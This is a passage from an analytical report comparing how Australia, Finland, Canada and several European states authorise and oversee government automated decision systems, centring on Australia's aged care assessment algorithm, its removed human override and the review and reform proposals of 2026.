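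The department has also pointed to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to change the algorithm. These would have given the algorithm a much better basis, but the department's secretary confirmed that nobody had trialled the final version before the launch (HelloCare, 2026). The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reported from another Senate hearing that no outside expert had audited the results either. At that hearing, Pocock described an audit in which clinicians would independently assess a sample of older people and the department would compare their judgement with the algorithm's.

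An even better test of the tool would follow people over time to see whether those at each level received enough care to stay well. An article from The Conversation, republished by Open Forum, found no public evidence of such a study. Experts had instead estimated how much support people would need based on their answers. The article also warned that errors in the 11 clinical tests add up. As a hypothetical example, if each test were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. The real effect is smaller because few people take all 11 tests and one wrong result does not always change a person's level.

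The tool had no prior scrutiny by the test set out at the start. An outside firm gave a written opinion before the launch, but it covered the data rather than the system, and the public could read it only after the algorithm was in use.

### The case for consistency

The government justifies a binding algorithm by arguing that the old system treated similar people differently. Greg Pugh, who runs the department's home support division, told the Senate hearing that funding had often depended on where people lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20–25% of home care packages at the highest of the old levels, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in health could hardly explain a gap that wide. Pugh added that people had accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which he took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

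The second figure is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when they cannot find a care worker or are saving for a time when they will need more help. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* objects to the assumption that clinical assessors approve more support than people need.

A standardised tool can be consistent without being accurate. Davy points out in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that such a tool treats everyone the same way even if their needs do not fit its categories. However, she does not consider the aged care tool a second Robodebt, because an assessor still interviews each person.

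In June 2026 Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, denied that the algorithm was meant to save money (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). But he opposed restoring the override, saying it would cost A$6–11 billion and lengthen waiting times by about five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, called these figures unsubstantiated.

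These figures are hard to reconcile with his statement that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". Even if every override raised someone's funding by A$20,000 a year, the largest gap between neighbouring levels, it would take 300,000 person-years of extra funding to cost A$6 billion. The government must therefore expect assessors to use overrides often, and mostly to raise funding. The old figures give it some reason to expect that, but a narrower rule could limit the risk. The department could require written reasons, publish the rate of overrides in each region and investigate organisations with unusual rates.

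The Inspector-General of Aged Care oversees the aged care system for the government. In *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, she accepted that the tool's purpose is consistency but concluded that several features of the programme also ration access and limit spending. She also pointed out a weakness in the Act. Its Statement of Rights for older people binds only the companies and charities that provide care. The government must follow a separate Statement of Principles when it sets policy, but the Act specifies no consequences if it does not.

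### What a review can change

A person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing for a review. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that a review can take up to 90 days.

If the reviewer finds that the assessor entered a wrong answer or missed something, the corrected answers may produce a higher level. But the Rules presumably bind the reviewer as well as the delegate, so a reviewer who agrees with every answer has no obvious power to choose another level. The same limit would apply on appeal, because Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal generally has the same powers as the official whose decision it reviews and must apply valid rules.

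Under Robodebt, tribunal members could rule that the method was unlawful. In aged care the law prescribes the method, so a tribunal member who thought the algorithm had badly underestimated a person's needs might still have to uphold the result. A court could decide whether the Rules go beyond the Act, but an older person waiting for help with washing and meals is unlikely to bring such a case.

Review requests rose steeply all the same. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 between the launch and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of them:

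- 132 led to a changed or cancelled decision;
- 92 confirmed the original decision;
- people withdrew 215 requests;
- the department found that 102 had no legal standing.

That leaves 65 without a stated outcome. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. An earlier figure was much lower, with 24 changes among the first 181 finalised reviews, but that total probably included withdrawn and invalid requests.

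These numbers do not measure how often the algorithm is wrong. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate, fewer than one in a hundred people assessed asked for a review. Most may have been satisfied, but many people do not know why they received a particular level, so it is hard for them to tell whether there is anything to contest. Some of the changes will also have corrected an assessor's mistake rather than a fault in the algorithm. How often delegates challenged a result would have been a useful measure of the algorithm's faults, but officials told the Senate that they did not know.

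The priority category can matter as much as the funding level. Lynne Meehan, a former intensive care worker, told SBS News (*'Never seen anything so complicated'*) that her father, John Wilson, received a low priority. He died at 91 before any funding arrived. A review that took three months to succeed could not have helped people in his position much.

### Changes and proposals in 2026

By early 2026 politicians, doctors and advocates for older people were calling for the override's return. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, spoke of "robo aged care" in February. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine called the tool "unsafe". Lynda Henderson, a former carer who had served on the working group that helped design it, said she felt "fury" at how the government was using it.

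The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that it began with complaints about the tool and did not examine the algorithm directly. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) also raised concerns about whether reviews worked when a person's circumstances changed.

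The government made its first changes in June. On the 3rd it announced a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the algorithm had repeatedly failed to account for how fast they were deteriorating. It could do this by amending the Rules, without waiting for a new Act. Supporters of delegated legislation promise this kind of speed, but the change helped only one group, whose illness is well known and easy to define. On 4 June Rae said he was not satisfied with how the tool set priorities, and gave the department three months to review it.

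Later that month the government let assessors reopen a completed assessment to correct a genuine error. If the algorithm then produces a different level, the assessor's manager can exercise judgement in choosing between the two results, but cannot select any other level.

Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, wanted to go further. Her private bill, the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, would let qualified assessors vary a result they considered wrong in their clinical judgement. Decision notices would have to explain how officials had used the tool. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm was wrong could ask for a new assessment. This last clause would do most to correct past errors because it would reopen cases in which the 28 days had passed, though each person would still have to apply.

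The Senate passed the bill around the end of June, with only Labor, the governing party, against it. Labor has the numbers to block it in the House of Representatives (Brown, *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*). On the same day, Rae promised an alternative mechanism. A delegate who thought a result did not fit could escalate the case to the System Governor, who would have discretion to decide. Ruston replied that only an Act could guarantee human review. The two proposals differ a good deal in practice. Ruston's bill would leave the judgement with the people who do the assessments, while under Rae's mechanism the head of a large department, or someone acting for them, would decide each case on paper.

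The Ombudsman published the results of the investigation on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how the tool turned answers into results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on openness and review and the other on independent auditing. A proposed general law on automated decisions is meant to address both. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and welcomed the information published that month, but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

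The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so a year after the launch nobody outside the department had measured how often people received a wrong result. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

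A month later, a Senate committee reached a similar conclusion in an interim report on Support at Home. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that the committee wanted clinicians to be able to override the algorithm. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reported that the committee also called for immediate changes to the law.

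The government expects its review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, fourteen months after the tool's launch. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, which is due to report to Parliament in the first half of 2027. It has not promised to reassess everyone who received a level since November 2025, so people who never complained still have no remedy.

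### Computer-generated disability budgets

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for Australians with disabilities, is moving toward a similar system. Assessors will score a person's needs, and computer-guided planning tools will generate a budget from the result, a process critics call "robo-planning". Davy considers this a closer parallel to the aged care tool than Robodebt is, because the government has not published the weights for either system.

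In 2026 the government introduced a bill to change the NDIS that largely keeps the cuts from the May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). A Senate inquiry received thousands of submissions and published an interim report by the start of July. The World Socialist Web Site's *Australia* (2026), which opposes the bill, called the report a whitewash and predicted that Labor would push the bill through. On 17 August SBS News expected the Senate to pass the bill that week with support from the opposition Coalition, whose spokeswoman had just taken the aged care override through the same house.

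In *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, Weisenberger (2026) objects that an algorithm would control people's care and that "stripping humans out of the process" would damage their lives. Advocates for disabled people also fear that the cuts will take effect before the states have alternative services ready.

Review rights matter even more here than in aged care because the government has already counted on the savings. A budget that is too low adds to those savings until someone corrects it, so the agency has little financial reason to look for such errors. How many are corrected will depend on whether a planner or tribunal can raise the budget or can only send the person back for another assessment.

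## Government-wide rules in Finland, Canada and Australia

Australia's Aged Care Act covers a single programme, and a separate bill covers disability budgets. A state can instead write one set of rules for every agency that automates decisions, as Finland did with a general law in 2023. Canada has relied since 2019 on a directive that a committee of ministers issued without a vote in Parliament. Australia has been preparing a framework since the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one, but its agencies still work under separate Acts.

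### Finland's tax software and its missing legal basis

Finnish agencies use automated decisions mostly in tax and social insurance, where officials handle very large numbers of similar cases. In *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025) trace the general law on automated decisions to criticism of this practice by the parliamentary ombudsman, who checks whether authorities act lawfully, and by parliament's Constitutional Law Committee.

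On 20 November 2019 the deputy ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, ruled on the tax administration's automated procedure. In one case, a taxpayer's file contained conflicting information about the type of tax. The software sent several requests for clarification, which did not resolve the conflict, and then issued a decision that raised the tax by 20% and added a late-payment penalty. The taxpayer had already paid the tax and had to apply for a correction to have the charge removed.

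Sakslin's main objection was that the tax administration had widely automated its decisions without a proper legal examination. In Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia's *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), a statement on the draft law, she recalled finding this regrettable. The Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of the government's work, raised similar questions about Kela, the agency that pays social benefits. According to a Finnish parliamentary committee report, the two overseers found that both agencies' automated procedures lacked the necessary legal basis.

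The Finnish constitution also makes civil servants personally liable for their official acts, including under criminal law. This rule is hard to apply when a program refuses a claim and no official has seen the file. The tax administration always assigned the liability to "process owners", the managers in charge of each procedure, but Sakslin considered this too indirect to comply with the constitution. The immigration service wanted to make the manager of its services liable. The Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution before they pass, rejected this proposal as formal and artificial.

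The committee asked the government to examine the need for a general law and, in the meantime, to stop proposing automation rules for individual sectors, the approach Australia had taken in 46 Acts. The government introduced its bill in September 2022 and the committee gave its opinion in January 2023, according to a timeline by Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law. Parliament adopted the bill on 23 February, and it took effect on 1 May. That was almost three and a half years after Sakslin's ruling, and agencies were still running older systems.

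### What the Finnish law requires

The law added one chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act, on which decisions an agency may automate, and another to the Act on information management, on how to introduce and monitor a system. The text in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp* sets out these steps:

1. The agency makes sure that the case needs no individual judgement, or has an official make that part of the assessment first.
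2. People write the program's rules in advance. The documentation must show how the rules avoid discrimination, how the agency establishes the facts and hears the person, and how it gives reasons. Someone with the task of checking its lawfulness approves it.
3. The agency checks that the program follows these documents. It names one person to answer for quality before launch, and another to answer for monitoring and faults afterwards.
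4. It takes a written deployment decision, which gives the legal grounds, the supporting documents, the planned start date and the decision-maker, and publishes it on its website.
5. Each decision informs the recipient that a computer made it and where to find the deployment decision.
6. The recipient can ask the agency, free of charge, to correct any part of the decision, and a person must deal with the request. The agency need not offer this if it granted the application and nobody else was a party.
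7. If the agency finds a fault that could affect results, it must act without delay and record the fault, its effects and the remedy.

The agency must also be able to show, for at least five years, which rules it used to decide a particular case and where in the process a person took part. Such a requirement would be useful in Denmark, where the benefits authority overwrites its list of flagged cases.

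The law addresses the liability problem by requiring people to be named in steps 2 and 3, so that prosecutors can identify who approved an unlawful rule. It also extends officials' criminal liability to public employees who are not civil servants, because many of them build and maintain these systems. Under the Finnish law, someone would have had to sign a document explaining why Robodebt's averaging was lawful. Social Services had already advised that it was not, so a careful official might well have refused.

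Step 2 also excludes machine learning, because people must write the rules. Germany too limits full automation to cases without discretion, but Mäntylä and colleagues note that its systems may learn from data. Sweden's law is much looser. Since July 2018, its Administration Act has allowed authorities to make decisions by automated procedure, in a clause almost as bare as Australia's section 6A.

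The line between judgement and rules is less clear than the law suggests. Mäntylä and colleagues cite research showing that designers make subjective choices when they select and frame rules, and that readers can't always tell whether a legal term leaves room for discretion. Australian officials could have described averaging as a mechanical calculation that required no judgement, and it would have met the first condition even though it was wrong.

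The law is weaker on past mistakes. It requires the agency to fix a faulty program but leaves the correction of earlier decisions to other provisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, as translated on Finlex (2003), the official legal database, a person has 30 days to request a correction. An agency must correct an obvious calculation error, but it only "may" revoke a decision that misapplied the law. It can do so on its own initiative, even if the person never complained, but it must start within five years of the decision. The Australian government agreed to refund Robodebt's victims about five years after the first letters, so a similar delay in Finland would put the oldest cases close to that limit.

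The law has no expiry clause. It set a one-time deadline for existing systems, which could stay in use only if they received a deployment decision within 18 months, by 1 November 2024. Agencies therefore had to review the programs they had been running without an adequate legal basis, but no outside body had to approve the results.

### How Finnish agencies apply the law

Agencies publish their deployment decisions, so outsiders can see how the law works in practice. One of the clearest is Kela's *Toimeentulotuen laskun automaattinen hylkääminen ja päätöksen antaminen* (2026), on social assistance, Finland's benefit of last resort. Claimants send Kela their healthcare bills, but social assistance does not cover charges for appointments missed without cancelling. Since 1 June 2026, a program has refused claims for these charges. Under the rules, cases that fall outside set limits go to an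 official.

Kela tested the program before launch and had its language staff check the wording of the letters. It now monitors the results mainly by having staff review a random sample of automatic decisions, which can catch errors that claimants have not noticed. The deployment decision names the head of a development unit, who made it. Anyone whose claim the program refuses can ask for a correction and then go to an administrative court.

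The document explains the program's purpose but not its exact conditions, because Kela keeps the processing rules in a separate file. It also gives no target for how many refusals staff will check. Nobody can appeal against the deployment decision itself. If a welfare organisation thought some missed appointments deserved individual judgement, for instance because the claimant was in hospital, it would have to find a claimant with a refusal to contest. The clinic that charged the fee may be the better place to raise that problem, but only Kela decides whether its rule leaves room for individual judgement.

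Kela also automated a much larger change in unemployment benefits. According to Kela's *Automaattinen lakkautusratkaisu peruspäivärahaan tai työmarkkinatukeen ja automaattinen yleistukiratkaisu siirtymäajalla* (2026), a program has been ending two existing benefits and deciding on a new general benefit during the transition since 1 May. The deployment decision is dated 30 April, and the program started at midnight. This was legal because the law requires a decision before launch but sets no minimum period for outside comment.

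Other agencies describe a similarly cautious approach. The State Treasury, Valtiokonttori (2026), automates some compensation claims against the state but rules out artificial intelligence and statistical models. It sets out the rules in an annex to its deployment decision. The transport agency, Traficom, does not use learning systems for automated decisions either, and passes any case that needs further investigation to an official.

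None of these systems met the test for prior scrutiny set out at the start. An agency writes, tests, approves and monitors its own program, and no regulator or expert has to examine it first. Outsiders examined the general law carefully, but people affected by the decisions had little part in this. Two researchers read all the statements that organisations submitted during the drafting and found citizens' views "conspicuously absent", according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*. They saw the law as a reform on the administration's terms.

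### Systems that assist an official

The Finnish rules apply only when a computer settles a case without a person reviewing and approving the result. The patent and registration office, PRH, says they do not cover systems that draft decisions for its officers to handle. The agency need not publish a deployment decision for such a system, even if an officer approves hundreds of drafts a day and may add little to them. Supporting systems may also use machine learning. A model like the ones that choose whom to inspect in France and Denmark would therefore fall outside the 2023 law, although data protection law would still apply.

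The Finnish government wants to go further and let AI systems make official decisions, as its programme sets out. The finance ministry (Valtiovarainministeriö) asked agencies what they needed this for and, according to its *Väliraportti, tammikuu 2025* (2025), found only one use, which the technology might be ready for in about two years. It concluded that such decisions were not a matter for the near future. The ban on machine learning had therefore hindered agencies little by then, but their needs may have grown since, because AI systems have improved a great deal.

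By 2026 ministers had begun to loosen the rules, starting with advice rather than formal decisions. Valtioneuvosto's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), a bill that the government wants in force from January 2027, would let agencies use AI to give advice. Agencies must currently check the content of a chatbot's advice beforehand, which rules out many AI systems. Under the bill, they would have to monitor whether the advice was lawful and make sure that people could also get advice from a human.

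Another draft would let a medical device, with or without AI, assess how urgently a patient needs care. The ombudsman's office (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia) criticised it in *Hallituksen esitysluonnos laiksi terveydenhuoltolain 51 §:n muuttamisesta* (2026). The draft required only that the automation suit Finnish healthcare and rest on medically acceptable criteria, and it did not explain the first condition. Patients would have to consent and could always ask for a professional's assessment, which the office considered essential. But the office pointed out that Finnish general law still does not settle which official is liable when an AI system decides. The general law allowed ministers to avoid this question, but the health bill raises it again.

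The EU's AI Act covers part of this gap, whether a parliament or an agency introduced the system. It classes as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Mäntylä and colleagues note that such systems need human oversight and enough transparency for officials to interpret the results, and that the authority must assess the effects on fundamental rights, including discrimination. The authority must also register the system in an EU database, keep its logs and inform the people concerned. Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside the Act, so the Act will not affect most of Finland's automated decisions. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems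 comply.

### Canada's directive

Canada's directive on automated decision-making took effect in April 2019 and already covers both AI and other automated systems that make or support administrative decisions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, an overview for officials. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees the federal administration, issued the directive, and its secretariat runs it. Parliament did not pass an Act on the subject, so this is a form of administrative adoption, but one that ministers used to restrict agencies.

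The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers partial automation. It lists examples of administrative decisions that range from assessing benefit applications to launching an investigation into a person's conduct, so a score that helped to choose whom to investigate would appear to fall under the directive. The French family benefit funds' score and the Danish benefit models would probably have needed an assessment in Canada, although their operators maintain that people make the decisions.

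Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production. It must review the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The assessment is an online questionnaire about matters such as the project, the data, the type of decision and the people affected. The answers produce a score, which places the system in one of four levels. The version that followed the directive's third review attached these requirements to them:

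| Impact level | Outside expert review | Notice to the people affected | Who may decide | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | None | None | The computer alone | None |
| II: moderate | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The computer alone | None |
| III: high | At least one expert | Notice and a published description of the system | A person takes the final decision | Head of the department |
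| IV: very high | At least two experts | Notice and a published description of the system | A person takes the final decision | Treasury Board |

The expert may come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist company, and the department must publish the review or a summary. No other instrument in these countries comes as close to requiring prior scrutiny, because the expert examines the system, whereas the CNIL and the Dutch Council of State commented on legal texts. However, the department chooses the expert and may be paying them, and a reviewer from another federal department may not be entirely independent either.

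The scoring gives departments some influence over their own obligations. A system falls into Level III if it scores more than half of the maximum points for impact. But a department that reports enough measures to reduce the risk, such as consultation and bias testing, can reduce the system's score by 15%. A system at 55% would drop to about 47%, which is Level II, and could then decide without an official. Rewarding precautions makes sense because well-tested systems are safer, but in this example the department could remove the official on the basis of promises that it had assessed itself.

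The immigration department has published an assessment of a model that sorts visitor visa applications. The model can find simple applications eligible without an officer, but it cannot refuse one. An officer still checks whether those applicants may enter the country. If the model wrongly sends a good application to an officer, the applicant loses time but still gets a full assessment. Finland's law takes a similar approach by dropping the right to a correction when the computer grants everything the person asked for.

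### Whether Canadian departments comply

Departments have published few assessments compared with the number of systems in use. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government. At the time, the federal government's open data site listed fewer than two dozen assessments. The figures are not directly comparable, because many tools on the register don't make or support decisions about individuals, and some predate the directive. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that some departments skipped the assessment or decided too easily that they didn't need one.

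The secretariat's own *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identifies weaknesses. Its chapter on challenges and risks covers scope, peer review and the timing of publication, among other subjects. Publishing an assessment after launch would defeat much of its purpose, because it couldn't help anyone object beforehand.

The directive is also easy to revise. After the third review, the government's chief information officer announced the amendments in a message to the heads of departments (Government of Canada, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*). A fourth review was under way by late 2024 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024), and an amended version took effect in June 2025. Few parliaments would have returned to the same Act four times in six years. In its *AI Project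 Support Toolkit* (2026), the government still tells departments to consult the directive before they adopt AI.

Ministers can weaken the rules just as quickly, without a parliamentary vote that the public could follow. A department that ignores the directive breaks an internal instruction, and the government can discipline its officials. A person who never received notice of an automated decision has no Act to rely on. They can ask the Federal Court to review the decision on ordinary grounds such as procedural fairness, and a missing assessment might support their case, but judges do not normally enforce a policy as law.

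The directive and the Finnish law therefore protect people at different stages:

| | Finland's law | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Programs that settle a case by fixed rules | Programs that make or support a decision, including those that learn from data |
| Outside examination before launch | None | Expert review at Levels II to IV |
| What the public can read | Deployment decision | Impact assessment, and the expert review or a summary |
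| Role of a person | Handles requests for correction | Takes the final decision at Levels III and IV |
| End date for each system | None | None |
| Enforcement | Courts and the overseers of legality | The government itself |

Canada's rules provide better safeguards before a system launches, while Finland's are better afterwards. In Finland, a claimant can insist that a person reconsider an automatic refusal, and an official who neglects the duty to monitor a program may be prosecuted. In Canada, an expert is more likely to have found a fault before launch, provided the department followed the directive.

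### Australia's unfinished framework

The Royal Commission made two recommendations on automated decisions, which the Australian Attorney-General's Department quotes in its consultation paper. Under recommendation 17.1, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Wherever an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear route to a review, the agency's website should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Under recommendation 17.2, the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit the technical aspects of automated systems, as well as their fairness, bias and ease of use.

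Publishing the business rules would go further than Finland's law, which requires publication of only the deployment decision and some general information. It might have stopped Robodebt early. If Human Services had published its averaging rule in 2015, welfare lawyers could have objected at once, as Social Services had done in private. The recommendation would have helped less with the problem the aged care tool created, because it gives officials and reviewers no power to depart from a result.

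Both recommendations were only to "consider" reform, so by accepting them the government committed itself only to considering new legislation and a body to audit automated systems. The department published its consultation paper in November 2024, sixteen months after the Royal Commission reported, and left the existing provisions in force while it worked on a replacement. Ministers could therefore go for years without changing any agency's duties and still say they had accepted the recommendations.

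Recent Acts tend to include more safeguards. The Senate committees that scrutinise bills and delegated legislation also help, often relying on the Administrative Review Council's 2004 report when they examine clauses on automation. But a committee can raise a concern only when a minister proposes new text, so it has no say over new programs under an old clause such as section 6A.

A general law could repeat that problem on a larger scale. The department wants the new framework to give "clear authority" for automation, with appropriate safeguards. If Parliament granted the authority in broad terms and left the safeguards to guidance, every agency would have something like section 6A. Finland's law also grants a general power, but it limits that power to cases without discretion and imposes duties that the agency can't waive. The Finnish parliament had less freedom to omit these protections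 because its Constitutional Law Committee had insisted on them.

A narrower duty begins on 10 December 2026. Amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations and federal agencies to describe in their privacy policies what personal information their programs use for decisions that could significantly affect people, and what types of decision the programs make. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the privacy regulator began collecting views on guidance in May. The duty will make it easier to find out which agencies use automation, but a privacy policy need not show how a program reaches a result. People also have to read the policy to learn anything from it, whereas a Finnish agency must inform each recipient in the decision itself.

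In July 2026 the government listed the broader framework among its AI safety priorities, with the Attorney-General in charge. Pollock's report mentions no date for a bill. The government has also set up a committee of experts from across the public service to review its uses of AI. The committee may be able to catch a bad proposal, but like the Canadian secretariat, it is part of the government whose systems it examines.

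Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament from Western Australia, did not wait. On 7 September she introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, which she presents in Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It has three main elements:

- Agencies would have to be open about where they use automated decisions.
- High-risk decisions would need human oversight, with a power to override the result.
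- People affected would have a right to a fast and genuine review.

The second would give programmes across government the override that the Senate had voted to restore in aged care. Chaney objects that the government's own remedy there covers only results that are "clearly incorrect" and does not apply to disability budgets or welfare payments. The override goes beyond recommendation 17.1. It would conflict directly with the government's concern about cost, since assessors who can raise a budget in aged care could presumably do the same in other programmes.

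Chaney developed the bill from a policy paper she published in March, after consulting legal experts, advocates and more than 760 people in her constituency. Over 80% of those she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, and nearly 80% wanted mandatory rules. These figures are weak evidence of national opinion because people who answer their local member's survey are not a representative sample of Australians. The bill needs Labor's support, and Labor is preparing its own framework.

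## Does the route explain the differences between the cases?

The table compares nine cases by the tests set out at the start. If the date of the first wrong decision is unknown, the time to correction is counted from the system's first use.

| Case | Legal instrument | Outside examination before launch | What the public could read | Expiry date | Who found the fault | Time to correction | Remedy |
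|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Budget measure, no Act | None | Name and cost | None | Government lawyers in private, then tribunals and legal aid | About 5 years | Refunds and compensation |
| Australian aged care tool | Act and Rules, with equations outside them | Consultants, on trial data | Act and Rules; algorithm after 11 months | None in practice | Assessors, applicants, senators, Ombudsman | 13 months so far | Review case by case |
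| SyRI | Act and decree | Council of State and data protection authority, on the texts | Texts and project notices | None | Campaigners and a court | 6 years to the ruling | Court set the legislation aside |
| Dutch childcare benefit model | General powers | None | Nothing | None | A lawyer, journalists, members of parliament, ombudsman | Over 12 years so far | At least €30,000 per recognised parent |
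| French tax data mining (CFVR) | Ministerial orders | CNIL, on draft orders | Orders | None | No proven fault | Not applicable | None |
| French platform data | Article 154 and a decree | CNIL and Conseil constitutionnel, on the texts | Texts and opinions | Three years, then renewed | CNIL and Conseil constitutionnel | Before launch | One ground for collection removed |
| French family benefit scores | Agency decision | CNIL, on data processing | Little until 2022; current code since 2026 | None | Campaigners and journalists; no ruling yet | 16 years so far | None so far |
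| Danish benefit models | Acts of 2012 and 2015 | None of the models | Acts | None | Amnesty; no ruling | 11 years so far | None |
| Gladsaxe | Exemption refused | Ministry and parliament, on the plan | The plan | Never launched | Journalists and politicians | Stopped before launch | None needed |

Four of these systems rest on Acts and four on a decision by a ministry or agency, while Gladsaxe never got the authority it needed. The clearest difference between the two groups is what the public could read. People could learn from each of the four Acts that a power existed and roughly what it was for. Among the administrative systems, only CFVR had its own published legal text with this information.

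The legislated and administrative systems received almost the same scrutiny before launch. No outside body examined the working software of any of the eight. Public bodies commented on legal texts or data processing in at least two legislated cases and two administrative ones, and the CNIL took part in three of those four. An active data protection authority therefore seems to matter more for prior scrutiny than the route does.

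### What else differs within each country

The French tax tools are the closest pair, because the same administration uses both to choose whom to audit. The platform tool got an end date, a compulsory evaluation and a constitutional ruling before launch, and CFVR got none of these. But some of the extra protection was a response to the platform tool itself, which the CNIL found more worrying than CFVR. That protection would probably have been weaker if the ministry had taken CFVR to Parliament instead.

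The Australian systems differ in much more than the route. Under Robodebt, the government demanded money that people had already spent, without a proper investigation, whereas the aged care tool allocates future funding after an interview. The aged care tool also came after the Royal Commission, when senators and journalists knew what questions to ask. The Ombudsman's 2017 report helped Robodebt to continue, but the same office criticised the aged care tool within a year of its launch. Experience with Robodebt explains that change at least as well as legislation does.

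In the Netherlands, the legislated system did much less damage, but mainly because it barely worked. SyRI's five projects produced few leads that anyone followed up, while the benefits office dealt with every parent who claimed. Both Danish cases needed a law, so they differ not in route but in whether parliament had already granted the power or still had to vote on it.

### Rival explanations

The content of a law explains some differences that the route cannot. Denmark's benefits authority and the French tax administration both operate under an Act, but the Danish Act allows "general control" of claimants and lets the authority decide on the models. The French provision, Article 154, lists the offences, the kinds of data and the deadlines for deletion. The CNIL and the Conseil constitutionnel could object to particular items because the text listed them.

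More detailed rules do not always protect people better, however. The detail in Article 154 is a safeguard because it restricts what the administration may do to a taxpayer. The Australian aged care rules are very detailed, but their detail is not a safeguard because it prevents assessors from helping someone whose needs the algorithm has underestimated.

Much of the difference between Europe and Australia comes from the courts' power to review the law itself. Dutch judges could set SyRI's legislation aside because the European Convention on Human Rights ranks above it. Australia has no national bill of rights, so its courts can decide whether the aged care rules go beyond the Act, but have few grounds for rejecting the Act itself. Australia's Parliament can also make unlawful conduct lawful retrospectively, as it did with income apportionment in 2025. An Act is therefore useful to challengers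 in the Netherlands or France because they can contest it in court, but in Australia it may mostly protect the agency.

Ombudsmen and tribunals found faults under both routes but could rarely make an agency correct them for everyone. Tribunal members ruled against Robodebt more than two years before it ended. The department responsible for aged care merely "noted" the Ombudsman's main recommendation. In 2017 the Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of parents. Stronger ombudsmen and tribunals would probably get faults corrected sooner, whether or not a system had its own Act, especially if agencies had to apply a ruling to all similar cases.

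Nearly every case drew press and campaign attention, so attention alone cannot explain why some systems stopped. Its timing mattered more, as the two Danish cases showed. Legislation can make such attention more effective, but only if there is a bill to vote on or a power about to expire.

The kind of error probably explains the remedies better than any other factor. Robodebt and the Dutch tax administration both sent people demands for money. Victims could compare the demands with payslips or childcare invoices, and the governments could add up what they owed. These are the only two cases in which the state has paid large sums in compensation. When a model wrongly selects someone for inspection, the person may never learn why an inspector came, and the harm is hard to value in money. Nobody has compensated the families selected by SyRI, CNAF or the Danish authority, whether the system rested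 on an Act, as two did, or not. The aged care tool falls in between, because applicants see the result but have no correct figure to compare it with.

### An expiry date in practice: French algorithmic video surveillance

Only one system in the table had an expiry date, which is too few to judge how well expiry clauses work. French algorithmic video surveillance has a longer record, because Parliament has set three successive end dates for it since 2023. The software does not decide anything about a named person, so it does not make automated decisions, but the Act that authorised it contained many of the safeguards that supporters of legislation want.

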